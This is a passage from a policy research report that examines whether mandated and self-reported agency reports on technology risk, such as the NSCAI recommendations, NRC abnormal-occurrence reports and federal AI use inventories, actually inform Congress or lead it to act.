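Their measure is a form of mandated self-reporting, since agencies produce the figures about their own mistakes. It had an unusually good chance of working because Congress received a dollar figure every year on a subject both parties cared about. The risks of a new technology could rarely be reported so simply. Two decades of these figures did not lead to a clear improvement, which suggests that informing legislators is often the easier part of solving a problem.

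Ban and Hill also found that an agency's reported rate tended to rise in the year of the hearing. From the transcripts, they concluded that officials were probably looking harder for errors and finding more of them. The same could happen with reports on accidents or near misses. An agency that starts to take a hazard seriously may report more incidents than one that ignores it. A committee that punishes the increase would teach agencies to stop looking. Ban and Hill see the later falls in the rate as real improvements, but some of them might have come from officials searching less hard again.

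A drop of a tenth of a percentage point from a rate of 4 to 6 percent is a reduction of about 2 percent, far smaller than Feinstein's 18.5 percent. Much of the gap is probably due to the different kinds of problem the two studies examined. Officials can finish an overdue database if a committee embarrasses them enough, but improper payments depend partly on old computer systems, missing paperwork and dishonest applicants, which a hearing can't do much about. By that reasoning, hearings should work better on a missed safety deadline than on a hazard engineers don't yet know how to fix.

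### Committee reports and later bills

Theriault's *The Legislative Effectiveness of Congressional Oversight Reports* examines whether information leads to legislation, which neither study of hearings did. It covers reports that the House and Senate oversight committees published between 1999 and 2020. Committee members and their staff write these reports about the executive branch, so Congress is the author rather than the audience.

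Theriault found that after the committees published a report on a topic, they were more likely to receive bills on that topic. Topics in reports by majority-party staff appeared more often in later legislative activity than topics in reports by minority-party staff, and this gap was larger in the House than in the Senate.

The first result could mean that the reports gave members ideas for bills. It could equally mean that a committee already planning to legislate wrote a report to build its case, which is how a congressional aide in earlier research described members using information. Most bills also never leave committee, so a rise in bills doesn't show that the law changed.

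The gap between majority and minority reports suggests that much of a report's influence depends on who publishes it, since the majority controls the committee's agenda. If reports influenced legislation mainly through the facts in them, a well-researched minority report should do about as well as a majority one. The gap is larger in the House, where the majority has more control than in the Senate, which is consistent with this explanation. But majority staff might also write better reports because they have more resources, or choose more promising subjects.

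Either way, the result isn't encouraging for mandated reports. An agency can't introduce a bill or schedule a hearing, so its report depends on a member taking up the subject, and a minority member who does so will probably get less far than a majority member.

### Independent reports with a specific request

Agency reports can also be compared with GAO's recommendations to Congress. GAO has no programme of its own to defend, sometimes recommends that Congress itself pass a law or take some other step, and keeps a list of the recommendations Congress has not yet acted on. An agency's report on its own risks usually has none of these advantages.

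GAO's list had 272 open recommendations in early 2025. The following year, GAO counted 11 as fully addressed, or about 4 percent if all 11 came from the earlier list. At that pace, Congress would need about 25 years to clear the list even if GAO added nothing to it.

This understates GAO's influence. Recommendations that Congress adopted quickly are no longer on the list, so those that remain tend to be expensive, difficult or controversial. The count of 11 also excludes recommendations that Congress partly acted on, and one year is a short time to pass a law. Members may also have read a recommendation, considered it carefully and disagreed.

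But anyone can use the list to see how often Congress acts after an independent expert has told it exactly what to do. No such list exists for mandated reports. Many of them describe a situation without recommending any action by Congress, so even a careful reader may not learn what the agency thinks legislators should do.

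## Case histories: technology-risk reports followed from mandate to result

Because no such list exists for mandated reports, a researcher has to start with the law that ordered a report, then follow the report through delivery and publication to whatever Congress did next.

Case histories favour successful reports, because people write about the ones Congress acted on, and a report that nobody opened leaves little to follow. Influence is also hard to prove, because a bill that cites a report might have had the same sponsors and wording without it. Checking whether a similar bill existed before the report helps, but what Congress would have done without the report remains a matter of judgement.

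### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the fiscal 2019 NDAA, which became law in August 2018. The commission was a temporary body of 15 people who were to recommend how the country could advance AI for national security. Unlike most writers of mandated reports, it had no programme to defend. According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, the law gave it nine subjects to examine, including research investment, the workforce and data standards. Only two, the risks of military use and ethical concerns, were directly about harm.

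The commission missed its first deadline. Under the original schedule, its first report was due by February 2019 and annual reports in August 2019 and August 2020, and the commission was to end in October 2020 (C4ISRNET, *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future*, 2019). The commissioners did not begin work until the spring of 2019. An internal schedule, released under the Freedom of Information Act (NSCAI, 2020), gave May as the due date for the first report, but the report went out in July. Congress amended the mandate in the next year's defence law (Federal Register, 2020). The final report came out in March 2021, and the commission closed that October, a year later than first planned.

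NSCAI's first report was five months late, but this did little harm because the commission then reported more often than it had to. The commissioners explained in a 2020 memo, *First Quarter Recommendations*, that they would not save their ideas for the final report, partly because of that year's "authorization and budget timelines". The armed services committees usually draft the defence bill in spring and early summer, so an annual report in August would have missed the drafting. The commission also wrote some of its recommendations as draft legislation, which saved committee staff some drafting. When its leaders testified while the fiscal 2021 bill was pending, they could point out that the bill already included NSCAI recommendations.

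Nearly all of this was public. The commission streamed five meetings online and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. This openness wasn't entirely voluntary. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had sued the commission, and a federal court ruled in 2019 that it had to comply with the Freedom of Information Act.

The commission counted more than 19 of its recommendations in the fiscal 2021 NDAA, according to Leishman (2021), in *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*. Jim Langevin and Elise Stefanik, who had pushed for the commission's creation and led the House Armed Services subcommittee that handled the subject, did much to put them there. At a conference in March 2021, they gave as examples that the law had moved the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center up to report to the department's leadership and that it included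 the National AI Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research, MeriTalk's Lamar Johnson reported. Later that year they added nearly a dozen more of the commission's recommendations to their committee's draft of the next defence bill, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC’s FY ‘22 NDAA*. Adding these to the 19 would overstate the total, because a committee draft isn't the final law.

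ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247* shows that Congress also required the Secretary of Defense to tell the defence committees each year for two years which of the commission's recommendations the department would carry out, on what timetable, and why it rejected any others. This is a good way to get an answer from an agency. But the replies go to committees whose reports are exempt from the public repository, so outsiders can't easily use them to count the recommendations the Pentagon accepted.

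The commission had less success with funding. Its final report proposed at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI. Three years later, in the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*, four senators were still asking appropriators to reach that figure "as soon as possible". They also encouraged the executive branch to share the results of its AI studies with Congress in good time, which suggests they weren't confident of getting them.

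Some of the laws would probably have passed without the commission, including the best-known one on Stefanik's list, the AI research law that Congress passed in 2020. Three senators introduced a bill for a national AI initiative in May 2019, two months before the commission's first report, and the leaders of the House science committee introduced their own version in March 2020. The commission more plausibly influenced provisions that few outsiders campaign for, such as where an office sits in the Pentagon. Without it, Congress would probably have given the Pentagon fewer and vaguer instructions.

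The result is even weaker evidence that reports inform legislators about risk. Most of the provisions that Langevin and Stefanik promoted were meant to help the Pentagon adopt AI faster. EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021) lists the safeguards in the final report, including mandatory risk assessments, an independent auditor for AI systems and a task force to propose legal restrictions. EPIC complained that the commission did not ask Congress itself to prohibit or limit any use of AI. In the fiscal 2023 defence law, Congress took up part of the commission's advice on responsible use, but only by telling the White House budget office to "consider" it when writing guidance for agencies.

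### Why appointment by Congress helped

Committee leaders in Congress picked 12 of the 15 commissioners, and the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce picked the other three, according to a list of nominations published by NSCAI. The leaders of the armed services, intelligence and commerce committees in each chamber picked two commissioners per committee. Both Republicans and Democrats took part. Mac Thornberry, a Republican who had chaired the House Armed Services Committee, nominated the commission's chair, Eric Schmidt. The fiscal 2021 law that adopted many of the commission's recommendations is named after Thornberry.

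This arrangement gave committee leaders who had nominated commissioners some reason to read the reports and someone to call with questions. It also kept the Pentagon from editing the text. But some commissioners had ties to companies that stood to gain from higher government spending on AI. Schmidt had run Google, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, and Safra Catz ran Oracle. These ties may help explain why the commission was more specific about investment than about limits.

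The same 2018 law created a similar body on cyberattacks, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, whose commissioners included sitting members of Congress. Its successor project, CSC 2.0, tracks what became of the recommendations. In its *2022 Annual Report on Implementation* (2022), 22 of the original 82 were on track, 10 had made limited progress and 2 faced serious barriers, which leaves 48 that were finished or close to it. A year later, CSC 2.0 (2023) counted nearly 70 percent of a longer list of 116 as finished or close to it. These figures are high, but they come from the people who made the recommendations. The gains also may not last, since CSC 2.0 (2025) reported that budget cuts and vacant leadership posts had slowed progress.

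Both commissions also had the advantage of working through the yearly defence bill. Kraus (2026) observes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal AI lawmaking since late 2022 has happened in that bill. A commission that gave equally good advice to committees with no annual bill might have done much worse, so the appointments alone can't explain the two commissions' success.

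A better comparison may come soon. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021* describes a provision that allowed, but did not require, the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee on threats from emerging technology. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) describes a firmer provision, which requires a Pentagon steering committee to assess where AI is heading and what risks it brings, and to report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The subject overlaps with the AI commission's, and the same kind of law ordered both reports, but Pentagon officials will write this one. If Congress adopts few of their ideas, that would be some evidence that it matters who appoints the authors.

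### Abnormal occurrences at nuclear sites

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear power plants and many other civilian uses of radioactive material, has reported accidents to Congress for about 50 years. The requirement dates from 1974 and appears in the U.S. Code's *Abnormal occurrence reports*. An abnormal occurrence is an unscheduled event that the NRC "determines is significant" for public health or safety. For each one, the NRC must give the date and place, the likely consequences, the cause, and any steps taken to prevent a repeat. Reports were quarterly until a 1995 law made them annual. A note in the code suggests that the same law ended the requirement in May 2000, in which case the NRC's reports since then have been voluntary.

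Congress let the agency set the reporting threshold, although a court can review its decisions. The NRC published its first criteria in 1977 and has revised them several times, most recently in August 2025. An unintended dose to an adult counts if it reaches 250 millisieverts in a year, five times the normal legal limit for radiation workers. The threshold for a fetus is 50 millisieverts. Other criteria cover lost or stolen radioactive sources, major failures of safety equipment, and medical treatments that deliver a large dose to the wrong part of the body.

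Few events qualify as abnormal occurrences. The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* describes eight for fiscal 2021 (2022 edition), nine for fiscal 2022 (2023 edition), and eight for fiscal 2024 (2025 edition). NRC (2008) described five, all at medical institutions.

The fiscal 2025 edition of the NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* describes nine events, none at a power plant. In North Carolina, a radiographer spent the night at a hotel and found the next morning that a device containing radioactive iridium was missing from the vehicle. At a factory in Indiana, two workers set a bucket of radioactive waste on the floor beside them and kept working for about 20 minutes. The NRC hired a consultant to check the factory's estimates of their doses, and the consultant concluded that the estimate for one worker's skin dose was too high. Few mandated reports offer readers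 this kind of independent check on a self-reported number.

Two of the nine entries describe a fault in a newer technology. A software error at a Dallas hospital broke the link between two brain scans that staff use to aim a gamma knife, a radiation device. Patients received radiation in the wrong part of the brain in four sessions in 2025. Staff noticed in September, searched their records and found that the first case had happened in February. The hospital stopped similar treatments, and the manufacturer began an investigation. A committee aide who read this could ask how many other hospitals use the same software.

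That aide would have read the report late, however. The fiscal year ended in September 2025, and the NRC announced publication in the Federal Register (2026) on 16 June, more than eight months later. King (2026), the NRC's executive director for operations, had asked the commissioners to approve the draft in a memo that shows 16 sign-offs between late December and 5 March. The NRC also tells Congress about significant events as they happen, so the annual report serves more as a record than as a warning.

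Three of the nine events happened in 2023. New York State reported one of them only in 2025, after new calculations showed that the dose was high enough to count. The other two were in the NRC's event database, but NRC staff and a contractor had failed to recognise that they counted. They identified one of these, the overexposure of a pregnant worker in Massachusetts, on 28 January 2026, while NRC offices were still signing off the draft. The timing suggests that preparing the report helped them find it, and the NRC is now changing how it screens events. This modestly supports the idea that writing a report can improve an agency's work even if nobody in Congress reads it.

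In January 1979, GAO's *Reporting Unscheduled Events at Commercial Nuclear Facilities* described how the NRC relied on reports from the companies it regulated to learn about safety problems. In a letter to the NRC's chairman, GAO called for procedures to make sure that staff identified every safety problem in those reports. On 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

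The owner of Three Mile Island later sued the government, arguing that the NRC should have warned it about a similar incident at an Ohio reactor in 1977. An appeals court rejected the claim in 1984. Engineers had seen the Ohio incident 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, but the warning did not reach the operators who needed it. The NRC could have done almost anything Congress could have done with that information, and done it sooner.

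Congress acted after the Three Mile Island accident, but not because of a report. By 23 May 1979 it had passed a law giving the President's commission on the accident the power to issue subpoenas. The NRC still had to send the Senate its usual quarterly report for January to March, but the accident was already national news. For the last quarter of 1979, when reactor safety was still a major political issue, the NRC reported no abnormal occurrences at operating power plants. Such a report lists only events above a threshold, so it can be accurate and still give legislators little information about the chance of another accident.

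No law appears to have resulted from these reports, and federal nuclear policy would probably look much the same without them. This is unsurprising because most of the events are small, and the hospital or regulator has usually dealt with them before Congress hears about them. The reports are still worth having because they are short and follow the same format every year, so a sudden jump from nine events to 40 would be hard to miss. Anyone comparing years would have to check whether the NRC had changed its criteria, as it did seven weeks before the end of fiscal 2025.

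### The deepfake reports

In section 9004 of the fiscal 2021 NDAA, Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to report on "digital content forgery". The section defines this as using AI and similar techniques to fabricate or manipulate audio, images or text with intent to mislead. The first report was due by 1 January 2022, and others were to follow annually for five years. The department had to cover how foreign governments could use forgeries, how people use them to harass or defraud others, and how to detect them. The reports had to be unclassified but could have a classified annex. A year earlier, Congress had ordered the Director of National Intelligence to report separately to the intelligence committees on foreign deepfakes.

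It is unclear whether the Department of Homeland Security has delivered every edition, or done so on time. The GovInfo repository is little help with the earliest one, which was due almost two years before agencies began depositing reports there. Neither the department nor Congress publishes anything like the cyber commission's tally, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a committee acted on any of the findings.

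The main deepfake law that followed, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, had a different origin. Enacted in May 2025, it makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Its lead sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, built the case for it around Elliston Berry, a Texan who was 14 when a classmate circulated fake nude pictures of her. This is a good example of what McCubbins and Schwartz called a fire alarm, an outside complaint that prompts Congress to act.

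The law would almost certainly have passed without the reports. The sponsors or their staff may have read one, but they didn't need a technical assessment to see that the pictures were harmful, and the removal rule doesn't depend on detecting a forgery. Technical advice would matter more for a law against foreign disinformation, where regulators have to tell real recordings from fake ones and there may be no individual victim to complain. The reports might also have influenced decisions about detection research, though that would be much harder to see than a new criminal offence.

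### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once employed its own experts to study technology. From the mid-1960s, a House science subcommittee held hearings on how legislators could learn about the risks of new technologies. The hearings led to the Technology Assessment Act of 1972, which created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office and decided which of the studies requested by committees to approve. The office produced about 700 reports before Congress stopped funding it in 1995, according to opening remarks in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Experts Needed* (2020), the record of a 2019 hearing.

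OTA studies usually had no legal deadline, and many took more than a year. But the committee that received a study had asked for it, and the people who wrote it answered to Congress, not to an agency.

In 1983 the office reviewed the research on lie detectors and found very little scientific evidence that they worked for screening employees. The CIA and the Pentagon used such tests themselves, so a report from either would have been easy to dismiss. Five years later, Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen job applicants or staff. Labour unions had been campaigning for a ban and a number of states already had restrictions, so a federal law might well have come anyway. The study probably settled a factual argument between employers and unions, but the question of government screening remained open because the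 Act exempts government employers.

The OTA was independent of the agencies but not of Congress, which closed it. Frank Lucas, the senior Republican on the science committee in 2019, was in Congress at the time. He recalled that many Republicans thought the office duplicated other sources and had "strayed from its intended purpose" of being unbiased. Whether or not they were right, an advisory office that Congress can abolish has to keep both parties reasonably happy. The NRC's list of accidents has continued for 31 years since the OTA closed.

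The Congressional Research Service and GAO took over some of the functions of the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress has funded technology assessments at GAO since 2007, and GAO later set up a separate science and technology team at appropriators' request. Eddie Bernice Johnson, who chaired the science committee in 2019, thought GAO was still "far from filling the gap". Appropriators also paid for a study by the National Academy of Public Administration, which favoured strengthening the two agencies over recreating the old office.

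Harvard's Belfer Center disagreed in *Building a 21st Century Congress*, which drew on the views of more than 140 people, including former members, congressional staff, scientists and lobbyists, and concluded that Congress needed a new support agency for science and technology. People who agree to discuss scientific advice for Congress probably value it more than most, so their support for a new agency isn't surprising. Their account of how staff work is more useful. Staff went to the Congressional Research Service for quick summaries, but they regarded executive branch officials as the technical experts and often consulted them before drafting a bill. They wanted outside advice to be short, timely and written for them, and they found some of what they received biased or too dense.

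The Belfer researchers blamed the shortage of in-house expertise for Congress's failure to pass substantial laws on subjects such as data privacy, and thought political gridlock was too shallow an explanation. The AI commission's record only partly supports their view. The commission gave Congress expert advice, draft bills and a bipartisan consensus, and Congress quickly adopted many of its cheaper proposals. But the $32 billion a year required agreement on spending, which technical advice could not supply.

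## Audits of federal agencies' reports on their own use of AI

Federal agencies also have to report on the AI they use or regulate. Agencies send most of these documents to the White House budget office or post them for the public instead of sending them to Congress, so most are not mandated reports in the strict sense. They are still good evidence of how agencies report on their own technology. Agencies are supposed to post them online, so researchers can check the whole government without asking committees what they received.

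### Who ordered the documents

In February 2019 President Trump ordered agencies with power over AI to publish plans for regulating it. The plans had to follow guidance that the White House budget office issued in November 2020, about 16 months late. Agencies then had until 17 May 2021 to publish their plans. A second order, in December 2020, required agencies to publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. It exempted military and intelligence agencies and independent regulators.

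The AI in Government Act of 2020 required agencies to post plans for following budget-office guidance on their own use of AI. The only report it required for Congress was a plan from the government's personnel office for a new job category for AI specialists, due in May 2021. In 2022 the Advancing American AI Act made the yearly public inventories a legal requirement, as FedScoop explains. It was part of the defence law that also set up the GovInfo repository.

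In March 2024, under an order from President Biden, the budget office issued a memo that also required agencies to write compliance plans explaining how they would follow its rules on using AI. An agency that used no AI covered by the rules and expected to use none had to post a written statement instead, according to Biometric Update, a trade news site. Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025, but a new memo that April kept the compliance plans and also required an AI strategy.

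| Document | Source of the duty | First due | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for regulating AI | 2019 presidential order | May 2021 | Budget office and agency website |
| Inventory of AI uses | 2020 presidential order, then a 2022 statute | March 2022 | Other agencies, then the public |
| Compliance plan | 2024 budget-office memo (the 2020 Act also calls for such plans) | September 2024 | Budget office and agency website |
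| AI strategy | 2025 budget-office memo | September 2025 | Agency website |

A committee therefore sees these documents only if its staff go looking for them. They also shouldn't appear on the Clerk's list.

### The Stanford audit of 2022

In the autumn of 2022, three Stanford researchers looked for public evidence that agencies had met the 45 requirements they identified in the two Trump orders and the 2020 Act. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) reports that they could verify fewer than 40 percent. Its detailed tables list only 12 requirements (27 percent) as implemented, 7 (16 percent) as not implemented and 26 (58 percent) as unknown, often because nobody had to publish anything.

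They found no evidence that agencies had met any of the 2020 Act's four requirements with deadlines. One was for the personnel office to send Congress a plan, which was by then 18 months overdue, though the office might have sent it directly to a committee without a public record.

The researchers first had to work out which agencies were required to produce plans on regulating AI, because the White House had never published a list and the official they asked did not tell them. They settled on 41 agencies: the cabinet-level ones, 19 independent regulators and the foreign-aid agency. They looked for each agency's plan at the web address the budget office had prescribed, through a general web search, on the agency's own site, and in the AI.gov library.

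Only five of the 41 agencies had posted a plan. Some of the other 36 may not have owed one, but they included NHTSA's parent, the Department of Transportation, which clearly regulates products that contain AI. The five plans also varied widely. The health department listed 11 statutes that let it regulate AI, while the Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section.

The researchers searched for inventories in the same four ways and found none for 168 (76 percent) of the 220 agencies that might have owed one. This figure could mislead, because the guidance did not specify whether an agency that used no AI had to say so, and such an agency might reasonably have posted nothing. A missing inventory is therefore ambiguous, as silence was in the earlier example of the hidden hazard.

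To get around this problem, Lawrence and colleagues used an earlier study that identified agencies using AI by 2019. Of 23 large agencies it identified, about half had no inventory. (The paper's table gives 11, or 48 percent, while its text implies 12.) The housing department had posted a statement that it had no relevant uses, although the earlier study had found some.

Agencies that did publish inventories left out some uses of AI. The Department of Homeland Security's list omitted the face recognition system that Customs and Border Protection uses to check travellers entering and leaving the country. Secrecy is an unlikely explanation, since the border agency had already published six privacy assessments of its biometric checks and a website about them. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses from three of its offices, but a fourth office had publicized more than 60 AI projects in 2020.

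Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of technical staff, a lack of leadership and vague rules. They also noted that agencies may take an order less seriously if they don't expect it to outlast the president. The budget office issued its guidance on regulating AI two weeks after Trump lost the 2020 election, so the plans were due under Biden.

### The follow-up of 2024

Compliance was much better two years later. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, counted the compliance plans that agencies had posted by 20 October 2024, about four weeks after they were due. Of the 24 largest agencies, 19 had posted on time and five late. Of 11 other large agencies, three had posted on time, three late and five not at all.

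Of the 35 agencies, only 22 (63 percent) met the deadline, but 30 (86 percent) in all had posted a plan or a statement that they used no AI. Wang and colleagues compare this 86 percent with the 12 percent of agencies that had posted plans for regulating AI in 2022. The two groups overlap only partly, and it is easier for an agency to describe its own rules for using AI than to work out which laws let it regulate AI. However, the 2022 researchers had given agencies an extra 18 months. The improvement is probably real, even if the two percentages exaggerate it.

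Of the 266 agencies the researchers examined, 55 had posted either a plan (42) or a statement (13). In *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, an analysis for EPIC, Tobin-Miyaji (2024) reported that about half of agencies complied on time and that the plans disclosed too little about how agencies' AI systems could affect people's rights and safety.

Wang and colleagues' figures on the 42 plans support that criticism. In 25 of them, the agency reported developing staff guidance on generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Fourteen specified safeguards, and nine explained how they worked. A committee aide could learn from most of these plans that an agency had a policy, but not what it would prevent.

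### Why more agencies complied

A template, a fixed date and a prescribed web address may help, but they can't be enough by themselves to get agencies to post their plans. The 2021 plans came with all three, and 36 of 41 agencies still posted nothing.

Two other requirements were new in 2024. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, and 33 of the 35 large agencies had publicly named theirs. Most of these officers already had another senior job, but reporters and auditors now knew whom to ask. An agency that used no AI had to say so in writing, so one that filed nothing had not complied. The State Department later rejected a similar check for international agreements, but more than a dozen agencies submitted these statements about AI.

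Outside checks on compliance probably also helped. After the Stanford researchers released their first findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation for not having one. The Department of Transportation submitted its plan for regulating AI in April 2024, nearly three years late but only four months after GAO had recommended that it do so. In September 2024, FedScoop contacted the largest agencies whose compliance plans it could not find, and several replied that theirs would be posted soon. Some of these agencies would no doubt have posted their documents anyway.

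The White House also cared more. In 2024, the president who had ordered the plans was still in office when they came due. These changes all happened within about two years, so comparing two dates can't separate their effects.

### The 2025 plans and 2026 inventories

The next round is a partial test because it kept the fixed date, the public posting and the named officers. The new compliance plans and the first AI strategies were due on 30 September 2025. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* found roughly 20 plans and 14 strategies from 22 agencies. Its reporters could find neither document for nine of the two dozen largest agencies.

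This looks worse than 2024, when all of the largest agencies posted within weeks. NASA and the Justice Department mentioned the government shutdown, which started on 1 October, the day after the deadline. The shutdown could explain why late documents stayed missing, but not why agencies missed the deadline. The reporters may also have overlooked some documents. They did not find a Department of Agriculture compliance plan dated 30 September, which is on a list kept by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the government.

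The plans had changed little in a year, and the Department of Energy described its obstacles in almost the same words. Under the budget office's rules, an agency may waive a safeguard for a particular AI system but should publish a summary when it does. No agency reported granting a waiver, but only four stated that they hadn't needed one, so it was again unclear whether the others had granted none or had failed to report them. AI.gov had also stopped listing the agencies' AI officers.

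The inventories fared better, at least in number. The budget office had moved the deadline to late January 2026 because of the shutdown. The Department of Homeland Security met that deadline and listed 238 uses, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). FedScoop calculated that this was nearly 37 percent more than in July 2025.

The Small Business Administration published its first inventory of AI uses two months late, in March 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a May report on the agency, found that officials couldn't explain why the earlier inventories were missing, citing poor records and staff turnover. The agency was among the eight that had responded to the Stanford audit. It presumably said it had nothing to list, since its officials believed until 2023 that it had no reportable uses. By the time it published an inventory, it had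 paused all its AI except seven pilot or pre-pilot projects. In September, its inspector general was still calling for better classification of its riskier uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

### Errors in the inventories

GAO has checked the contents of agencies' AI inventories as well as whether they exist. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current or planned uses, of which about 200 were in operation, and three reported none. Only five inventories had complete information on every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, and two included uses that the agencies later decided weren't AI. GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories, but by the summer of 2024 it had not marked any of the recommendations as completed.

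Agencies' reports can both omit AI uses and include systems that are not AI. In a separate audit of AI for cybersecurity at the Department of Homeland Security, GAO found that the department did not verify whether the systems on its list were AI. One of the two cybersecurity uses it had listed was not AI.

The most detailed recent audit is GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (March 2026), which covers the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The agency's internal inventory listed 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. The public could see fewer than half of them, because 65 were too sensitive to publish or exempt as research.

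GAO found at least one fault in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly 10 percent gave no status or stage of development. The IRS had built one tool to choose tax returns for research audits, and two other units now also used it to choose taxpayers for enforcement audits. A single entry covered all of these uses. GAO wanted separate entries because the risks to taxpayers differ. The IRS disagreed, saying the purpose was similar.

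Some of these faults had practical consequences. The IRS used the inventory's deployment dates to schedule its reviews of AI systems, and in late 2024 some of the dates were wrong. After GAO pointed out the errors, the agency fixed them in time to meet a budget-office deadline. But in early 2025, after staff cuts, the IRS stopped reviewing the quality of entries. Officials told GAO that they would rather have a partial entry than none. That is a sensible choice for a short-staffed office, but it means the list can grow while the information about each tool gets worse.

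The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations. Six months later, the Treasury's tax inspector general still found inconsistencies in how the IRS tracked its data checks for high-impact models, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). An AI use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

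### When the label triggers the rules

Each agency decides which of its own uses meet this definition. High-impact uses need safeguards, such as testing before deployment and a way for people to appeal, and the budget office told agencies to stop any that lacked them by 3 April 2026. An agency can therefore avoid this work by labeling a tool as not high-impact, or as a pilot, since limited pilots are exempt.

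FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes changes that the Department of Homeland Security made to its inventory in July, months after the deadline. Customs and Border Protection decided that an identity tool for travellers was not high-impact. It gave no reason and deleted the information on safeguards that it had already entered. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tool back to pilot status and deleted its safeguards section. The department had listed that tool as operational since September 2025. Both changes may have been justified, but the inventory doesn't give readers enough information to tell.

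Other changes made the list more accurate. The department reclassified one airport-screening tool as high-impact, and it disclosed that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025. For a year, the public inventory had listed that tool as not yet deployed.

GAO found in February that DHS's January AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. GAO's finding did not address whether the systems worked. The inventory includes ICE's face recognition app, Mobile Fortify, whereas the border agency's system was missing from the list in 2022. But the app's entry gives no error rate. Asked about monitoring for harm to civil liberties, ICE wrote that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" but gave no results. According to the entry, ICE does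 not test the matching models itself because another agency operates them.

An inventory can pass an audit and still omit the fact that matters most to a legislator, which for face recognition is how often the tool picks the wrong person. The budget office could fix this by adding a required field for measured error rates, so that agencies would have to test their tools or report that they hadn't.

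### Uses that nobody listed

GAO also found that the IRS inventory left out the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, including by biometrics. It also omitted several tools that the agency's criminal investigators used to gather online information for building cases. Officials responsible for the missing tools knew about the inventory but didn't realise that it covered AI bought from contractors. The criminal investigators said they planned to add seven more uses to the inventory.

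Auditors can find an omission like this only if they have another record to compare with the list, such as a contract, a privacy assessment or an interview. GAO had already examined the ID.me contract for another report. The Stanford researchers knew about the border agency's system because it had a website. Auditors would miss a tool that appears in no other record, so the actual number of omissions could be higher than the number they find.

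Audits of public lists also miss whatever an agency lists only internally. An inspector general found 66 uses that the Department of Homeland Security had kept off its public inventory without formal justification, EconoTimes reports. The largest gap is lawful, because the Department of Defense is exempt from the public inventories. The department had 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report for Congress on the department's responsible use of AI. Committees that want to know about all federal uses of AI have to get information on the department's uses separately.

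### Whether legislators use them

None of these audits measured whether anyone in Congress read the documents. The researchers and auditors checked websites and agencies' files, which don't show who read the documents. But Congress has shown a few signs of interest.

The clearest example is the Small Business Administration, which had not published an inventory of its AI uses by 2024. That year Senator Joni Ernst, then the senior Republican on the Senate's small business committee, wrote to the agency. According to ExecutiveGov, she asked why it had not reported certain uses of AI when officials had publicly acknowledged using it to detect fraud in loan programmes. She had learned about the AI from other sources, but the agency's duty to publish gave her a specific failure to ask about. The agency took about two more years to publish an inventory, and the seven uses on it were all at an early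 stage. The fraud tools may never have appeared on a public list.

In the IRS case, two House Democrats, Terri Sewell and Linda Sánchez, asked GAO to review the agency's use of AI, and GAO made the quality of the inventory one of its three main subjects. Their request shows that they wanted to know how the IRS used AI, but not that they had read the inventory. They may have asked GAO because they found the inventory unhelpful.

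GAO itself regularly reads the agencies' inventories. For a report on generative AI, it combined the inventories of 11 agencies and found that the number of AI uses they listed rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. A legislator could get that trend from one sentence in GAO's report instead of comparing two years of lists from 11 agencies. But the trend depends on how agencies define and divide up their uses. If the IRS followed GAO's advice and split its combined entries, its total would rise even if it added no new AI.

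## Experiments and audits in other industries: can self-reported risk be trusted?

GAO found many of the gaps in agencies' AI inventories by comparing them with other records, such as contracts. Researchers have checked companies' reports on their own pollution, crashes and faulty products in the same way, sometimes with much better data. The most informative case is a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a second team measured pollution at the same factories soon after the official auditors did.

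### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

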